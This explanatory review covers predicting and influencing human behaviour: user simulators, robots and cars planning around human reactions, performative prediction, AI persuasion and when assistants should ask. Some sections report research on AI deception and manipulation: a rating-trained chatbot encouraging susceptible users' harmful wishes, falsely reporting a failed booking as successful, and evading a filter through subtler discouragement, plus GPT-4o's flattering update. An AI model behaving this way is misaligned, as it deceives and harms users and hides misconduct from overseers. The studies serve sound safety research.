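| How often the agent succeeds | 92 | 88 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97 | 74 |
| Overall | 93 | 76 |

The simulated customers were too cooperative. They tended to give all the necessary information at the start, showed little real uncertainty, and, when the agent made a mistake, tried something else instead of objecting. This made the tasks easier, so agents succeeded more often with simulated customers than with real ones. An airline that relied on such a test could release an agent that fails when a customer forgets the booking number or loses patience.

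The simulators also gave the agent better ratings than people did. GPT-5.1 overestimated how human-like the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale, and its overall quality by 18%. Neither more capable models nor specialised ones were reliably better simulators. The four models designed to simulate users or imitate people scored between 47 and 67 overall.

The real gap may be larger, because the participants were playing a role and had no flight to miss, and real customers might be more impatient. The behaviour scores also compare groups, so even a simulator that scores 93 might not reproduce any particular customer's behaviour.

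### Commercial claims

On 12 November 2026, the New York company millionways launched Thorsten-4, which it calls a "Large Psychology Model". The software analyses interviews, emails and other texts to assess 50 traits and predict how a person will think, decide and act. The company claims its predictions are 90% accurate. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Can AI predict human behaviour?* (2026) examines the claim.

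The company says it checked the model's outputs against established psychological assessments and against what participants later did. But a program could match the results of a personality questionnaire 90% of the time and still be unable to predict whether someone will resign. Even for later behaviour, 90% accuracy means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of always predicting the most common outcome. If 90% of new employees stay for at least six months, predicting that everyone will stay is also 90% accurate.

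The article identifies no independent team that has verified the figure. It also points out that the launch announcement says Thorsten-4 predicts intent, while the company's research page says Thorsten does not infer intent. An unnamed hedge fund has reportedly begun using the software to trade a $50 million portfolio, but the 37% return the company cites came from a test that excluded trading costs. Several recruitment firms have compared the model's assessments with their own, but these comparisons show at most that the model agrees with recruiters.

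Language contains some information about personality. The article cites a pooled analysis of more than 85,000 people in which the kinds of words they used explained about 5% of the variation in their answers to personality questionnaires. A newer model may extract more than a word count can, but explaining 5% of the variation in questionnaire answers is so far from predicting behaviour with 90% accuracy that millionways should have to show how its model does it.

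A precise figure can also describe a much easier task than it suggests. 42AI, an Israeli company that forecasts the behaviour of brokers' clients, claims 98% accuracy in predicting market trades. According to UA.News' *Israeli startup 42AI announces $62.5 million for human behavior model*, its chief executive clarified that the figure refers to total trading flows falling within a predicted range, not to predicting each transaction. Any model can reach 98% if the range is wide enough. The company also reports an F1 score of 0.80 to 0.85 for the direction and volume of trading. If trading went up on 70% of days, a model that always predicted "up" would have an F1 score of 0.82.

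MoveTheNeedle.news proposes a test of Thorsten-4 that would settle much of the doubt about it. The company would have to state in advance which behaviour it was predicting, test the model on people who had no part in its development, and publish the errors. In hiring, it would record its predictions at the interview, wait until the new employees had faced real disagreements at work, and compare the predictions with what the employees did. The comparison should also include a recruiter's forecasts and a program that makes the same prediction for everyone.

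## When the machine's own action changes the reaction

The test proposed for Thorsten-4 would work only if nobody acted on the predictions before the results were known. Once a machine acts on a forecast, the person it describes may respond to that action, which can make a forecast wrong that would otherwise have been right. Forecasts about a bystander whom the machine never affects don't have this problem.

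*Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) studies robots that fail because they don't account for how people will respond to them. Suppose a robot 60 centimetres wide is moving along a corridor towards three people walking side by side, with gaps of 40 centimetres between them. Its software perfectly predicts the path each person would take if the robot weren't there. None of the gaps between those paths is wide enough, so the software rejects every way forward and the robot stops. But one of the three would probably turn her shoulders or step aside, as she would for another pedestrian.

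Trautman and Krause call this the freezing robot problem, a name that Soni and Fox later used for cars that always yield. Trautman and Krause conclude that the problem has little to do with how well the robot predicts each individual or how uncertain those predictions are. Better predictions would not help in the corridor, because they would still describe how people move when no robot is there.

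*Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015) argues that a robot can avoid freezing if it anticipates that people will cooperate, and develops a forecast in which people and robot make room for each other. *Frozone*, by Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020), instead predicts where the robot would freeze or get in people's way, then steers around that area. It reduced freezing by more than 80% in difficult scenes, but a detour needs space, which the corridor doesn't have. A robot that counts on cooperation can get through, unless the person it expects to step aside doesn't notice it, for example because she is looking at her phone.

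### A car that plans around the other driver

Cars have a similar choice when they change lanes. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, designed software that treats the other driver's response as something the car can influence. It works as follows:

1. Engineers use inverse reinforcement learning to estimate the driver's reward function, which might give points for speed and subtract them for near-collisions.
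2. The software considers a possible series of moves for the car.
3. It calculates which response to those moves would score highest for the driver.
4. It scores the combined result using the car's own reward function.
5. It searches for the moves whose predicted result scores highest for the car.

In symbols:

u_R* = argmax R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(x, u_R)), over the car's possible moves u_R

u_H*(x, u_R) = argmax R_H(x, u_R, u_H), over the driver's possible moves u_H

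Here x is the current situation, R_R is the car's reward and R_H is the driver's. The term u_H*(x, u_R) is the driver's best response to the car's action, u_R. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes this as a leader–follower game, in which the car moves first and the driver reacts.

Suppose the car needs to join a lane in which a woman is driving slightly behind it. The scores in this table are invented.

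| Car's move | Driver's response | Her score | Car's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Keep her speed | 0 | 1 |
| Wait | Brake | −1 | 2 |
| Edge in | Keep her speed | −10 | −100 |
| Edge in | Brake | −1 | 5 |

Software that treats her as a moving obstacle assumes that she will keep her speed whatever the car does. It predicts a score of −100 for edging in and 1 for waiting, so the car waits. Sadigh and colleagues' method predicts that she will keep her speed if the car waits but brake if it edges in, because braking would then score −1 for her and keeping her speed −10. The car's predicted score for edging in is now 5, so the car edges in.

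In their experiments, this kind of calculation produced several manoeuvres that nobody had programmed as signals. The car merged in front of a driver to slow her down, blocked two lanes to make her move to a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection so that she would go first. A user study suggested that the car could change the state of a human-driven car, such as its position or speed, as planned. But drivers who brake when a car first edges in might stop doing so after it has happened many times.

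### Drivers who do not yield

In the example, edging in is worthwhile only if the driver brakes more than about 96% of the time, because a single failure would be so harmful. The method predicts that she will brake because braking is best for her. If she is distracted, or would rather risk a collision than let the car in, the prediction is wrong and edging in could cause a collision.

*Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) warns that planners based on game theory were making cars more aggressive, although people are not perfectly rational. It proposes including courtesy in the plan. If the car in the example lost 5 points for forcing the driver to brake, edging in would score 0 and the car would wait.

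Drivers also learn. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* that most earlier methods assume a person will always respond to the same action in the same way. But a driver may speed up to block a car that has merged in front of her several times. If cars always yield to her, she may learn to drive aggressively around them. Suppose she always brakes at first, but each merge makes her one percentage point less likely to brake the next time. After four merges, edging in is no longer worthwhile, but software with a fixed model of her will keep doing it.

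A more cautious planner allows for several kinds of driver. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this driver never yields and a 90% chance that she always does. The expected score for edging in is 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 100 = −5.5, so the car should wait. It could also move slightly towards the lane to see what she does. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) designed software that probes drivers in this way to learn about their driving style or attention (*Planning for cars that coordinate with people*). They found that probing worked much better than just watching.

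If 90% of drivers who yield slow down at that first small movement, and 20% of those who never yield also do, Bayes' rule gives the updated chance that this driver never yields. If she slows down, that chance falls from 10% to 2.4%. Merging then has an expected score of about 2.5, which is better than waiting. If she doesn't slow down, the chance rises to 47%, and the car should stay where it is.

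Sagheb and colleagues extend this idea to repeated encounters. Their software assigns probabilities to different models of the person, including how her strategy may change in response to the robot, and updates those probabilities as it observes her. It then chooses actions for their effect on later encounters as well as the present one. Eleven people interacted with a drone, and 20 drove a simulated car alongside a driverless one. Over more than 25 encounters, the method maintained its influence on people better than earlier methods. These are small studies, and calculating an exact solution is practical only in simple situations. *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), which presents a car that adapts to other drivers at intersections, found no earlier controlled study of how such mutual adaptation affects the drivers.

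### Forecasts that help make themselves true

An institution that acts on a forecast can also change the outcome. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In their example, a bank estimates that a customer is likely to default on a loan and charges her a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A performative prediction can also prevent the outcome it predicts, in which case Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, call it self-negating. For instance, a forecast of heavy traffic may lead so many drivers to take another road that the traffic never builds up.

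Eurasia Review's *When AI Predicts Your Future, It Can Help Make That Future Happen* describes a hypothetical company whose software predicts that an employee will resign. Managers take her off a training programme and stop considering her for promotion. When she leaves, the software gets credit for a correct prediction.

An invented example shows how much credit the software could get. Suppose the company has 1,000 employees and the software flags 200 of them as likely to leave within a year. If managers ignore the list, 60 of the 200 leave, along with 80 of the other 800. If managers withdraw training and promotion from everyone on the list, 120 of the 200 leave.

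| | Managers ignore the list | Managers act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78% | 84% |
| Accuracy of always predicting "stay" | 86% | 80% |
| Balanced accuracy | 63% | 75% |
| MCC | 0.23 | 0.50 |

The software makes the same predictions in both columns, yet all its scores improve, rising from below the majority baseline to above it. The improvement comes entirely from 60 people who would otherwise have stayed.

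Even a list of 200 randomly chosen names could seem to predict resignations. If managers ignored the list, 14% of the people on it and 14% of everyone else would resign, and the MCC would be 0. If managers' treatment of the people on the list caused another 60 of them to resign, the MCC would be 0.30, about what the best language models scored when predicting which posts people in Serbia would like.

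The company could detect the problem by leaving a random half of the flagged employees alone. About 30% of that half would resign, compared with 60% of those whom managers treated differently. Eurasia Review recommends making such comparisons where they are ethical, and recording what managers did in response to each forecast.

Retraining the software on recent resignations would make the problem harder to see. The software would then predict that 60% of people like those on the list will leave, and that forecast would be well calibrated as long as managers kept treating them the same way. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable when it best fits the outcomes that result from using it, so retraining doesn't change it.

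A stable model may not have the smallest possible error. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, but their formula can also describe two equally large groups of employees:

Forecast chance of leaving = ½ + θX

Actual chance of leaving = ½ + μX + εθX

X is 1 for the first group and −1 for the second. The company chooses θ, which sets how far the forecasts differ from 50%. μ is the difference that would exist without forecasts, and ε is how strongly the forecasts affect people. Retraining leads to θ = μ/(1 − ε), but θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) gives the smallest average squared error. The table uses μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.25.

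| How the company sets the forecast | Forecast for the first group | Share of that group who leave | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| From records made before it used forecasts | 60% | 62.5% | 0.235 |
| By retraining until the forecast stops changing | 63.3% | 63.3% | 0.232 |
| By minimising the error | 70% | 65% | 0.230 |

The forecast with the smallest error exaggerates the risk. Its error is smallest because the exaggeration leads more of the first group to leave and more of the second group to stay, and people are easier to predict when their behaviour is less evenly divided. A company that judged its software only by this error would therefore prefer the version that changed people's behaviour most.

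A model can also be well calibrated on outcomes it helps to produce and still have the largest possible error on them, as *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves. For example, a forecast might give each person a 50% chance of leaving, and be correct because it made everyone equally likely to stay or leave.

### Véliz's objection

Carissa Véliz (2026), a philosopher at Oxford, argues more broadly in *The Economist* that attempts to predict people's future go together with attempts to control it. If we know what someone will do tomorrow, she writes, there is a good chance we are determining their behaviour. She also thinks AI makes contestable decisions look like facts. For example, managers might say the software identified an employee as likely to leave, when in fact they had decided to spend the training budget on somebody else.

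Véliz believes that a free society needs better preparation instead of more prediction, according to the publisher's summary of her book *Prophecy* (Swift Press, 2026). The company could prepare by training several people to do each job, so that it could cope with a resignation without predicting who would resign.

People's forecasts can also cause the outcomes they predict. A manager who denies someone training because he suspects she will leave may cause her resignation, just as the software would. A company can test the software's written forecasts by leaving half the flagged employees alone, but nobody is likely to record the manager's prediction or count his mistakes. However, software can repeat the same mistake at every company that uses it, while the manager's hunch affects only his own team. The fact that people make forecasts too is therefore a better reason to test forecasts than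 to use them without limits.

Véliz's objection also applies much better to some forecasts than to others. In the exercise studies, people who didn't intend to be active mostly weren't, and predicting this didn't require controlling them. A pedestrian benefits if a car predicts that she will step into the road. The objection is strongest when the forecaster has power over the person and loses little if the forecast is wrong, as with a bank that can raise a customer's interest rate.

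### When the reaction is the goal

The merging car makes a driver slow down so that it can enter her lane. A machine could use the same method with a person's reaction as its only goal. It would estimate how the person would respond to each possible message, then choose the message most likely to make them buy something, agree or give a good rating.

It is hard to say exactly where influence becomes manipulation. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) acknowledges that maximising a car's reward can "implicitly manipulate" what a human driver does. Sagheb and colleagues count a robot's effect on someone as influence only if it increases the robot's reward. Their definition doesn't depend on whether the person is better off, though that matters ethically and sometimes legally, under the EU's ban on certain manipulative practices.

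Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a chatbot can learn to manipulate users from ratings alone. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave the chatbot's replies a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers repeatedly trained the chatbot on these ratings and collected new ones.

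Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When simulated users in therapy-like conversations wanted approval for drug use or violence, the chatbot learned to encourage them. When a flight booking failed, it learned to tell the user it had succeeded, because the user, who couldn't see the error, then gave a better rating.

In those tests, every user rewarded bad behaviour. The researchers then repeated the therapy test with only some users doing so. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users approve only of harmful encouragement and the other 980 only of good advice. Giving everyone good advice gets 980 thumbs up, but a chatbot that can tell the two groups apart can get all 1,000. The trained model learned to tell them apart, even when only 2% of users rewarded bad behaviour. It encouraged those users' harmful wishes and behaved appropriately with nearly everyone else. The researchers had given the users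 who rewarded bad behaviour backgrounds that implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the result also held when the researchers didn't give the model this information.

When 2% of users were susceptible, an engineer who read 50 of this chatbot's conversations at random would expect to find only one with a susceptible user. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) showed no difference from the original model. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the model's test scores but reduced the harm only slightly, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations helped more, but in the booking task the chatbot switched from lying to discouraging people from making the trip, which is harder to detect.

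The experiment used only simulated users, which the researchers designed to reward bad behaviour in certain situations. It therefore shows what this kind of training can produce, but not how often it does. The researchers found similar effects in larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters.

A milder version of the problem later reached the public in an update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 after a few days because the model had become excessively flattering. The company said the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The incident supports the concern about training on ratings, but it doesn't show that the model targeted susceptible people.

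A machine can also change what people believe without speaking to them. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) asked models to give characters in a simulated building particular beliefs by moving objects and deciding who was in which room. To make a character wrongly believe that a coffee machine is in the kitchen, for example, a model could let her see it there, send her out of the room and then move the machine. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of the tasks and was the only one of six models to do better than the human participants.

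All the models produced true beliefs in a character more easily than false ones, which the paper calls a positive sign for safety. This may be weak evidence of whether a model would deceive people. A false belief is harder to produce because the model has to control what the character doesn't see. The characters were also passive, so none of them could become suspicious and go back to check.

### Persuading people better than experts do

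Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI persuasion on nearly 7,000 people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In the first three of their four experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system without being told which, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The table shows how much further each persuader moved people's attitudes than the control conversation did.

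| Persuader | Extra change in attitude, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | About 13 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours researching them. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

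The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting people donate any part of a £1 bonus after a conversation about the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years raised it by 7 pence.

The AI's main advantage was probably how much information it could provide. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups of persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. This is a correlation across only 13 groups, but the experiment that limited the AI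 supports the same explanation.

A factual style doesn't protect people from being misled. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and how much people thought their partner had made up was almost unrelated to how much the partner actually had.

When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. The participants were paid to have long text conversations with strangers, so the results may not apply to voters who can leave the conversation, or to persuasion by a friend they already trust.

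### How much knowing the person adds

Hackenburg and colleagues had the AI systems use the same basic strategy with everyone, providing information. The AI systems were more persuasive than people, by a statistically clear margin, in 45 of 49 subgroups, including groups defined by politics and personality. Human persuaders who said they had relied on stories, their partner's values or careful listening were no more persuasive than those who had relied on facts. But the AI systems could adapt their replies to what each person wrote, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of personalisation.

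In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested what makes AI models more persuasive in a study of almost 77,000 people. Further training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions about strategy made them up to 27% more persuasive. Personalising the arguments changed attitudes by less than one percentage point on average.

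*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi and colleagues, 2025) is more favourable to personalisation. When GPT-4 had details such as its opponent's age, education and politics, the odds that the opponent would move towards its position were 81% higher than in a debate between two people. That would raise a 50% chance to 64%. Without those details, GPT-4's advantage over people was not statistically significant. This suggests that the details helped, but a direct comparison of GPT-4 with and without them would be stronger evidence of how much.

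For political arguments, the larger study is the better guide. It suggests that a persuader can do well without an accurate model of the individual, which fits the finding that language models are still poor at predicting one person's reactions. Such a model matters more when the same message would please some people and put others off. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, good advice already satisfied 98% of users, and the chatbot could win approval from the rest only by identifying who would welcome harmful encouragement.

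## When to act on an inferred intention, when to ask and when to wait

A machine often has to decide whether to act before it is sure what a person wants. Suppose the household robot sees the woman get up from her chair and infers that she is probably going to the kitchen. It could carry her tea there, but if she is going to the front door, she will have to fetch the tea from the kitchen.

Let p be the probability that the robot's guess is right, B the value of helping correctly and C the cost of helping wrongly. Acting is worth pB − (1 − p)C on average, and doing nothing is worth 0, so the robot should act only when

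p > C / (B + C)

If taking the tea to the wrong room does four times as much harm as taking it to the right room does good, B is 1 and C is 4, so p must exceed 0.8.

The robot could also ask her. Suppose interrupting her with a question has a value of −0.2, and her answer reveals whether the robot's guess was right. The robot then helps if the guess was right and otherwise does nothing, so the expected value of asking is p − 0.2. Asking is the best choice when p is between 0.2 and 0.95.

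| Probability that the guess is right | Act | Ask | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −3.5 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 50% | −1.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 80% | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 88% | 0.4 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 98% | 0.9 | 0.78 | 0 |

Being able to ask therefore raises the probability needed to act from 0.8 to 0.95. More annoying questions narrow the range of probabilities in which asking is best, and if the annoyance were 0.8 or more, asking would never be best.

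The robot may also learn more by waiting. In the earlier example, one step to the left raised the kitchen's probability to 88%, and a second raised it to 98%. After waiting for the second step, the robot can act if she goes left again and ask if she goes right. That plan is worth 0.78 on average, compared with 0.68 for asking immediately, so waiting is better as long as the delay reduces the plan's value by less than about 0.10. A delay could do far more harm when a car is approaching a pedestrian.

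All this depends on p being calibrated. The software with β set too high, for example, gave a probability of 98% to a goal that was right only 60% of the time. A robot using that software would calculate an expected gain of 0.9 per action and act, but it would lose 1.0 on average, whereas asking would have gained 0.4. Underconfidence usually does less harm if it only makes the robot ask, because an unnecessary question reduces the gain by only 0.2.

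### Helping before the goal is clear

Some actions are useful whichever goal the person has. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea to robot arms that a person and a program control together. Many earlier systems predicted a single goal and gave no help until they were confident about it. A common version, called blending, then combined the user's joystick command with the program's movement towards that goal.

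Javdani and colleagues' program instead chooses the movement with the lowest expected cost across all the possible goals:

a* = argmin Σ P(g) Q_g(x, u, a), over the program's possible movements a

P(g) is the probability of goal g, which the program infers from the user's commands. Q_g is the penalty still to come in pursuing g, such as the remaining time, if the arm is at x, the user gives command u and the program adds movement a.

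In a test of this, participants used a joystick to position a fork above one of three bites of food, a task that matters to people who cannot feed themselves. The joystick could control only two kinds of movement at a time, so they had to keep switching modes. The blending program helped for only 31% of the time. It took 29.4 seconds on average to predict with confidence which bite someone wanted, and by then the user had usually done the hardest part, turning the fork to point downwards. The new program started turning the fork at once, because that was right for all three bites even if each had only a one-third probability of being the one the user wanted.

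The researchers analysed results from 22 people. The new method was faster and succeeded more often than blending or the joystick alone, and it needed less joystick movement. Participants also ranked it above blending. A fully automatic version was faster still, but it chose the bite itself, and one participant complained that it "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted".

In an easier test, ten people with experience in robotics picked up objects from a table faster with the new method but felt less in control. They leaned towards blending, with an average of 2.9 on a scale from 1 (preferred blending) to 7 (preferred the new method), although with so few people this could be chance. The program can also get in the way when its list of goals is slightly wrong. If the camera misjudged the position of a bite, the program kept pushing the fork back to the wrong place while the user tried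 to correct it.

Newer systems have the same difficulty. *SAPS* (2026) combines a person's commands with a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into movements. On a real robot, all three versions of the system succeeded more often than manual control. In simulation, only one did clearly better, and plain blending had the same success rate as manual control. When *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) compared SAPS with a newer method, 11 of 12 users preferred the newer one and eight ranked SAPS last. Users said SAPS "often resisted their inputs" and another system, CASPER, "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal". The newer method's own developers ran this comparison, so an independent group needs to repeat it.

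The benefit also depends on how hard the task is with manual control. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) reports that automatic alignment helped most when the robot had to travel through several rooms and line up with distant objects. Without it, the time needed to pick up a cup also varied more, with a standard deviation 2.3 times higher. When the user could see the object clearly, manual control was sometimes just as fast. In one trial, the software misdetected an object, which contributed to a delay of 1.25 minutes.

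### Forecasts that widen when a person does something unexpected

A robot that shares a room with someone has to stay out of her way even if it has no idea where she is going. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, use β, the rationality parameter from inverse planning, to measure how well the robot's model currently fits her. After each step, the robot updates the probability of each possible value:

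new P(β) ∝ P(step | β) × P(β)

Suppose the robot assumes that the woman is going to the kitchen, on her left, and considers β = 1 and β = 0.1 equally likely. It predicts a 72% chance that she will step left next. If she steps right, the probability of β = 0.1 rises to 79%, because that step is much less likely under β = 1. The predicted chance of a left step then falls to 62%, and after a second step to the right it falls to 57%. The robot still doesn't know where she is going, but its forecast now covers more places she could be, so it leaves her more room.

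Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them while a simulated drone flew through the same space. The drone's software was designed to keep the chance of a collision below 1%. The researchers compared their method with two programs that used a fixed β, one that made very confident predictions and one that made very uncertain ones.

- When people walked straight to a goal the robot knew about, the three programs did about equally well.
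- When people walked around a coffee spill that the robot didn't know about, the new method almost always kept a safe distance. The other two came closer to the person and took longer to reach their destination.
- When people walked to a goal missing from the robot's list, all three kept similar distances, but the new method was several seconds faster.

The method would not have solved the earlier problem of the cupboard next to the kitchen. The woman's steps towards the cupboard perfectly fit a walk to the kitchen, so the robot's confidence would rise. The method also assumes that people don't react to the drone, and the recorded people couldn't. Fisac and colleagues consider this assumption cautious, since real people would usually help to avoid a collision. But their estimate of the danger is slightly optimistic, because it uses the riskiest single moment on a path instead of adding up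 the risk over the whole path. They rely on constant replanning to make up for this.

### Asking for help with a guaranteed error rate

More recent work often uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns uncertain scores into a set of answers with a chosen probability of containing the right one. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), researchers have used it to plan in changing surroundings and to decide when a robot needs help.

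Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced the second use in a system called KnowNo. If someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are two bowls, one of them metal, the robot should ask which one. KnowNo works as follows:

1. Engineers collect example situations, 400 in most of the tests, and label the right action in each.
2. In each situation, a language model proposes four actions, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model gives each option a score from 0 to 1.
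3. For each example, the engineers calculate κ, which is 1 minus the score of the right option.
4. They choose an acceptable error rate, ε, and sort the N values of κ. The threshold, q̂, is the value in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. For 400 examples and an error rate of 15%, that is the 341st smallest.
5. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option with a score of at least 1 − q̂. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

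If q̂ is 0.7, for example, the robot keeps every option that scores at least 0.3. If the plastic bowl scores 0.55 and the metal one 0.35, it keeps both and asks. If they score 0.85 and 0.10, it keeps only the plastic bowl and picks it up.

The set will contain the right option at least 1 − ε of the time even if the language model's scores are badly calibrated, but a worse model makes the robot ask for help more often. In an office kitchen test with a target of 85%, the robot chose the right plan 87% of the time and asked for help in 67% of cases. A simpler method had to ask in 81% of cases to match that success rate, and a robot that never asked was right 62% of the time. With GPT-3.5, which is strongly biased towards certain answer letters, the system still met the target but asked in 86% of cases.

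The guarantee assumes that new situations come from the same mix as the examples. It no longer holds if someone calibrates a robot in one kitchen and then moves it to another where people phrase their requests differently. The guarantee also assumes that people answer the robot's questions correctly and that the robot can carry out its plan. In the office kitchen, 87% of the plans were right, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks.

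Even when the assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only the average over all situations, so the error rate can be higher when the robot acts without asking. Suppose a robot handles 1,000 requests, asks about 670 and acts without asking on the other 330. A 15% error rate allows 150 sets that leave out the right option. If all 150 were among the requests it didn't ask about, the robot would be wrong 45% of the time when it acted without asking. The guarantee would still hold, although the decision rule above requires p to exceed 0.95 in each case.

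Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, describe a system that allows for the possibility that a robot can't carry out its plan. The system predicts the results of ten possible movements and adds the option "none of the above". If only that option remains, the robot asks a person to take over and learns from the correction. They also found that a model's raw scores could be overconfident about what the user meant. For example, if a user asks a robot to put a block in the hole on their "dominant-hand side" and its sample movements all go to the right, the robot may ignore the possibility that the user is left-handed. Having the model list the possible meanings first reduced this error.

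When the task was to put a cup in a bin, people had to control the robot 6% of the time, compared with 10% when they decided for themselves when to step in and 16% when disagreement between several copies of the robot's control program triggered the request. The 6% figure slightly understates people's involvement because it counts each question as one time step, however long the person takes to answer. Asking also improved success on ambiguous instructions by 15 percentage points over a similar system without calibration, though the researchers tested only 20 such instructions per task.

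Other researchers are trying to make requests for help less frequent or better timed. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model so that fewer options remain, and reports substantially fewer requests. *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) studied robots whose mistakes build up gradually, such as an arm that drifts off course. In failed attempts, a conformal threshold on the model's uncertainty triggered a call for help at 12% of steps, while a small trained network did so at 47%. In successful attempts the rates were 3% and 5%. The trained network was therefore much better at noticing trouble, but experts had to label every step of its training examples.

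### Assistants that act on unstated wishes

Asking people what they want works only if they already know. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026), a review of 198 papers on interactive AI systems, distinguishes three reasons why a request might leave a detail open. Someone who asks for a birthday card may not care which font it uses, may have forgotten to mention that she wants a particular photograph, or may not know what the message should say until she sees some drafts. An assistant can choose the font and should ask about the photograph, but for the message it would do better to show her several versions.

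This fits Bratman's view that plans are partial. Ram and colleagues also found that systems almost never distinguish tentative preferences from firm commitments. An assistant that remembers what users tell it could therefore treat a passing remark about moving to Spain as a decision to go.

NUS Computing's *From Frustrated Commands to Cooperative Partners* (2025) describes CLIPS, an extension of Sequential Inverse Plan Search that infers a person's goal from her words as well as her actions. For each possible goal, a language model estimates how likely she would be to say what she said, and CLIPS combines these estimates with the evidence from her actions. If she says "Open the red door" and there are several red doors, CLIPS asks which one or chooses the door that keeps the most options open. The article reports that CLIPS was almost 97% accurate and did far better than GPT-4V, but GPT-4V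 dates from 2023 and the article promotes the work of the university's own professor.

Tests of language-model assistants have been less encouraging. *Proactive Agent* (Lu, Yang et al., 2025) tested whether models could predict from a user's computer activity when to offer help. The best model had an F1 score of 66%. It offered help whenever the user wanted it, but about half of its offers were unwanted. A program that offered help at every opportunity would also never miss a user who wanted it, so the F1 score is weak evidence that the model could identify when not to offer help. With p at about 0.5, these offers are worthwhile only if an unwanted one does less harm than a welcome one does good.

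Other assistants ask too little. *UserBench* (2025), by Qian, Liu and colleagues, used simulated users who revealed their travel preferences gradually and often indirectly. On average, the models' final answers satisfied all of a user's wishes only 20% of the time, and even the best models uncovered fewer than 30% of the preferences by asking. In *Ambig-SWE* (2025), Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed important details from programming tasks, and the models often failed to notice. When they did ask, the answers improved their performance by up to 74% compared with working without them. Developers have released much stronger models since these tests, and simulated users tend to be more cooperative than real ones, so the figures are only a rough guide to current assistants.

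### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models to do

Both companies have published rules on how far their models should go in guessing what a user wants. In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to follow explicit instructions and to address implied intent within reason, without overstepping. They should weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. In a conversation, the model should usually attempt an answer, state any assumptions and ask for details that would improve the answer. If the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious, it should ask first. For longer tasks that a model carries out on its own, OpenAI wants the user and the model to agree on what the model may do.

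In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic tells Claude to interpret a user's immediate request "neither too literally nor too liberally", and to consider her deeper goals, unstated standards, right to make her own decisions and long-term wellbeing. If a user asks for a word that means "happy", she probably wants several to choose from. If she asks for help with the flow of an essay, she probably doesn't want Claude to change its argument. A user who asks Claude to fix one bug presumably wants her whole program to work, so Claude should mention other bugs it notices but need not fix them. Claude should also avoid assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

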